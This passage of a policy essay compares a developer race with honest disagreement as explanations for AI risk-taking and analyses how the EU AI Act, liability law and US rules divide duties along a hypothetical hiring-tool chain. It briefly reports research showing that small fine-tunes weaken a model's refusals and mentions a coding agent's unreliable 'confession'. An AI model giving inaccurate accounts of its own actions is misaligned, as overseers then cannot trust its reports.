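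None of this would reveal a secret project in China unless China also admitted inspectors. Dasdan compares AI with successful arms control agreements on eight dimensions and judges it the harder case on most of them, but this is one researcher's qualitative assessment. The analysis of repeated play leaves out false alarms, even though a mistaken accusation could end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

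### A race or an honest mistake

The race model fits most of the events of 2026 better. The signers of the July letter work for rivals, agree that there is a danger and say that competition keeps them from slowing down alone. If honest disagreement were the main obstacle, comparing their views would have removed much of it. The length of Anthropic's delay also fits. In the model, a leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows, and Anthropic delayed by six weeks when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

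The unilateralist's curse better explains the disagreements that remain. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland expects safety to take many years of work. If developers disagree as much as they do, the most confident one will set the pace, even if it means well. One willing company, whatever its motive, can be enough to defeat another's restraint, as happened when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with suppliers that accepted its terms.

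The two explanations call for different remedies. Sharing evidence won't stop a developer that already knows the danger but is afraid of losing, so stopping the race requires a rule that binds every competitor. But someone must still judge which models are safe. Suppose Amodei's proposed government check existed and the agency, like each developer, had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous release. If its mistakes were independent of the developers', the chance of a dangerous release in the earlier example would fall from 40% to 2%. An agency that relied on the developers' tests would repeat some of their mistakes, so it would need to run its own tests.

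## How the law divides duties along the chain

A law like the one Amodei proposes would bind a few developers. Most organisations that build or use AI aren't racing competitors. For them, the law has to specify which firm in the chain must test the system, warn the others or pay for the damage. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns these responsibilities in detail, although many of its duties do not apply yet.

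A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates how the law divides duties. A developer trains a general-purpose model. An adapter fine-tunes it on past hiring decisions, an integrator builds it into software that ranks job applications, and an employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. An applicant with a good record gets no interview and wants to know why.

### Providers and deployers

The Act gives most duties to "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

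One chain can contain several providers, because the Act treats a model and a system built on it as separate things.

| Party | Term in the Act | Main duty or right | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Inform firms that build on the model (Article 53) | August 2025 |
| Adapter | Usually none; provider of a model after a very large modification | Document its changes | August 2025 |
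| Integrator | Provider of an AI system | Make a high-risk system safe before selling it (Article 16) | December 2027 |
| Deployer | Deployer | Use a high-risk system properly and watch over it (Article 26) | December 2027 |
| Affected third party | Affected person | Get an explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Disputable |

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's guide, *AI Act*, lists software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and scoring credit as high-risk. The appliance shop's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

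### What each firm owes the next

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires the developer to keep documentation up to date for firms that plan to build the model into their systems. The documentation must enable these firms to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties. The developer may protect its trade secrets. A developer that releases its model under an open-source licence doesn't have to supply this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

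The integrator has more duties because it provides a high-risk system. It must manage the system's risks, check the data behind it and design it so that people can oversee it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* lists further duties, such as keeping records, assessing the system before sale, registering it and correcting faults. For hiring software, the integrator can carry out its own assessment.

Under the Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the integrator's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and tell applicants that it uses the system on them. If the employer has reason to think the software is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and report the danger back up the chain to the integrator, as well as to the authorities.

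Few of these duties apply to the adapter, although its training data may well be the source of the hiring tool's bias. The Act covers the adapter mainly by requiring a contract. Under the Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. The integrator could use such an agreement to find out whose hiring decisions the adapter used as training data.

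These agreements work less well beyond a firm's direct suppliers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an integrator that rents a model through a cloud company. The integrator has a contract with the cloud company, but perhaps none with the model's developer or whoever sold the training data. AI agents make this harder still, because an agent may call a search engine in the middle of a task. The search company may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, let alone have signed an agreement.

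Schnurr also worries that suppliers may refuse to work with makers of high-risk products if the duty to share information is vague or excessive. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and large suppliers benefit from light duties, but the paper's examples are still realistic. The wording of Article 25 also has an odd result for open models. It exempts free open-source tools from the written agreement but not general-purpose models, so a developer that releases its model for free would apparently need a contract with integrators it doesn't know about.

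### When a customer becomes the provider

A firm further down the chain takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

That last rule could surprise a small business. Suppose a bakery with 12 staff pastes its job applications into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, instead of buying the hiring software. Schnurr thinks using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would likely count as a change of purpose. If so, the bakery would have to carry out the risk management, documentation and assessment that the Act requires of a software company.

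The chatbot's maker would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the bakery. Amendments from July 2026 specify that this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. However, the maker does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

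The exception reasonably spares a company from supporting a use it has forbidden, but it also rewards a company for writing a prohibition and never checking whether anyone obeys it. OpenAI's usage policy, which told toy makers to protect children, is a similar case. A bakery that overlooked the prohibition would have all of a provider's duties and no right under this article to the information it needs to meet them.

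### One third of the original computing power

Article 25's rules on changes concern systems. The Act does not say how much an adapter must change a *model* before it counts as the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose models, an adapter becomes a provider if its modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission calls the figure indicative and expected few adapters to reach it at first. An adapter that does reach it has limited duties. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that the adapter should document its own changes and can rely on the developer's documentation for the rest.

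Developers count computing power in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads. Suppose the original model has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its training took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

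and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

The adapter fine-tunes the model on 100,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 300 million tokens. This takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) = 1.26 × 10²⁰ operations,

or one 50,000th of the original training. To reach the threshold, the adapter would need five billion applications of that length, even if the model read each of them once.

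An adapter may not know how much computing power the developer used. The developer must give that figure to the Commission's AI Office on request, but the minimum information it must give downstream firms doesn't include it. If an adapter can neither learn nor estimate the figure, it uses a fixed one set by the guidelines. For a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the fixed figure is a third of that number. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³.

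The model in the example falls below 10²⁵, so an adapter without the developer's figure would face a fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations, 63 times lower than the true one. The hiring adapter stays far below both. But an adapter that trained the same model on another 240 billion tokens would use about 10²³ operations, and would count as a provider only if it didn't know the developer's figure. The fallback is strict because it assumes the smallest original model that would normally belong in each class. This is a sensible precaution, but an adapter's legal status can then depend on whether the developer chooses to share its figure.

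### Whether computing power tracks risk

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. In experiments by Seth and colleagues, training on small, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals, and such training takes far less than a third of the original computing power. Training an adapter that does use that much might add a skill such as Finnish and leave most of the model's risks unchanged.

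The threshold is practical because an adapter can calculate how much computing power it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the bills. Teichmann suggests other criteria, such as how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether the adapter intends it for a high-risk use. Behaviour is the more relevant measure, but the adapter would learn its legal status only after training, from safety tests that often disagree.

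For high-risk uses, the integrator has a provider's duties no matter how little computing power anyone used, so the hiring tool is covered. The gap is in modifications for other uses that take little computing power, such as the appliance shop's chatbot. The law could close much of this gap by requiring every company that fine-tunes a model for commercial use to rerun the developer's published safety tests afterwards and pass on the results. Full documentation could still be required only above the one-third threshold.

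### What applies in December 2026

Developers' duties under Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Bans on certain practices, such as recognising employees' emotions at work, also apply. Since August 2026, companies have generally had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers Articles 16, 25 and 26. For now, the developer has to document its model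 for the integrator, but the integrator doesn't yet have to make the hiring tool meet the Act's standard, and the employer doesn't yet have to supervise it.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticises the Omnibus for delaying them without fixing them. Waiting for the standards is defensible for duties that depend on them, such as measuring accuracy. But a company doesn't need a technical standard to tell its customers about failures it has already found, so that duty could have started on time.

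The delay also has effects after it ends, because an integrator that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a high-risk system before the new rules start can go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An integrator could release its hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years. If it later found a bias that only a redesign could remove, the redesigned tool would have to meet the full set of duties. The exemption spares companies from redoing finished work, but it also gives them a reason not to fix a faulty design.

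Supervision will be divided as well. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, along with systems made by the same company or group as the model they use. When different companies made the model and the system, a national authority normally supervises the integrator and the employer. Someone investigating the hiring tool would then have the same problem as the firms, because another office would hold part of the evidence.

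### Who pays for harm in Europe

The Act sets duties for companies but doesn't compensate the people they harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, lets some of those people claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component can each be liable for the full compensation. A firm that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

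Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. These rules help victims who can't see which company in the chain did what. If the chatbot's instructions caused a gas leak, the family upstairs could sue the integrator without working out whether the model, the fine-tuning or the missing manuals were at fault. They would still have to persuade the court that bad advice makes the software defective.

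The directive would not help the job applicant. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or a lost salary. It also doesn't cover businesses, so a company in PocketOS's position couldn't use it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help people like the applicant. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant can still sue under discrimination law. The employer then has to disprove discrimination, but only once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it, and someone who knows only that the software ranked them low has few such facts.

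### Who pays for harm in the United States

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. In October 2026 its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful a developer has to be. Both the developer and the organisation using the system shape what it does, so each can blame the other for the damage.

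Two cases offer some guidance. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which could make Workday, the integrator, liable for discrimination. The court did not decide whether anyone had discriminated. Earlier that year a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline, as deployer, responsible for them. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may clarify what duties a developer has to outsiders.

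Uncertainty about who will pay for damage can weaken every firm's incentive to prevent it. In an invented example, a flaw in the hiring tool will cause $1 million of damage, and any one of three firms could fix it for $300,000. Each firm thinks it has a 25% chance of having to pay for the damage. The fix would therefore save each firm an expected $250,000, which is less than it costs, so no firm makes it. A rule that made any one of the firms liable for the damage in advance would lead that firm to fix the flaw.

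State AI safety laws are clearer but narrower. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither requires an integrator to test its hiring software or an employer to check the results. Europe has postponed its own requirements for such testing and checking, so in December 2026 the special safety rules in both Europe and the United States fall mostly on developers.

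### Putting the duties mainly on developers

It makes sense to start with developers because they are few, they have money and expertise, and a single repair to a model reaches every product built on it. Teichmann adds the principle of control, that whoever controls the design should answer for it. In the hiring case, the developer could test whether the model ranks two CVs differently when they differ only in the name. If it fixed the problem, thousands of employers would benefit.

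The developer has never seen the adapter's training data. If that data came from companies that seldom hired women, fine-tuning could teach the model to prefer men after the developer's tests had found nothing wrong. A developer held responsible for this bias would probably forbid all use of its model in hiring. Some integrators would ignore the ban, and others would switch to an open model whose developer gave up control over its use by publishing the weights.

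### Putting the duties mainly on deployers

The case for placing duties on the employer is that it makes the decision, benefits from the saved labour and is the only firm in the chain whose name the applicant knows. *Article 86* of the Act follows this reasoning. When a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects someone, that person can require the deployer, here the employer, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair decision without such an explanation.

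It isn't clear whether the applicant could use this right today. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* says the right applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may add little because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

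A more serious objection is that the employer may not have the evidence to explain its decision. The employer could tell the applicant that the software ranked them 212th and that it interviewed only the top 50, but not why they ranked so low. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that companies often record the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, prompt or thresholds that produced a particular result. The supplier may also have replaced the model since. Asking the model to explain its ranking wouldn't solve this, because its answer would be no better evidence than the coding agent's "confession".

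The Act's rules on records leave part of this gap open. The integrator and the employer must each retain the logs they control. Records on the developer's or cloud company's servers may be outside both firms' control, so the employer can count on them only if someone in the chain has secured them by contract.

This is a strong reason for others to help the employer produce the explanation, but a weaker reason to release the employer from the duty. An employer that must explain its decisions has a reason to refuse software that keeps no records. A large company can insist on record-keeping when it negotiates a contract, but the bakery has to take what is on offer.

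Small employers also can't detect bias from their own results. Suppose the tool puts forward 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% from another. An employer with 20 applicants from each group would see 6 and 4 put forward, a difference that could easily be chance. An integrator that combined the results of 500 such employers would see 3,000 and 2,000, a difference too large to be chance. Combining results this way requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which European law normally protects. The Omnibus lets more kinds of company, including deployers, use such data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

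New York City places the duty on employers. Since 2023, those that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly independent bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for these audits from 391 employers and found 18. The law lets each employer decide whether its tool is covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many employers were breaking the law.

### Sharing the duties by control and knowledge

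Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each firm contributed to the risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented, but would keep the business at the end of the chain primarily responsible. Teichmann's principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability are similar. Applying these principles to the hiring tool might give the following division.

| Task | Best placed | Reason |
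|---|---|---|
| Test whether a changed name changes the ranking | Developer, then integrator | Each can test its own version |
| Check past hiring decisions for bias | Adapter | It has the data |
| Compare results across many employers | Integrator | It can combine the numbers |
| Check that the criteria suit the job, and overrule bad rankings | Employer | It knows the work |
| Answer the applicant | Employer, with the others' records | The applicant knows whom to ask |

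If the law merely told all four firms to prevent discrimination "as appropriate", each could assume that another had run the tests, and the tests might never be run. Under the theory of weak rules that backfire, a requirement on one firm can also lead its supplier to do less. The law therefore has to specify each firm's task and require proof that the firm did it.

Sharing is still the best of the three positions, provided that the applicant deals with one firm and doesn't have to work out which of four companies caused a low ranking. The employer should owe the applicant the explanation and any compensation, and should have the right to obtain records from the integrator and recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. The integrator would need the same rights against the adapter and the developer. If a supplier failed to keep the records, a court could presume that it was at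 fault, so that no supplier could save money by losing evidence.

The AI Act comes close to this on preventing harm, at least for high-risk systems once the postponed articles apply. It is weaker on the adapter, which it reaches mainly through contracts, and on customers whose supplier has opted out of helping them. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive leaves a larger gap in compensation, because no EU-wide rule lets the employer that rejected the applicant recover the cost from the firm that caused the bias.
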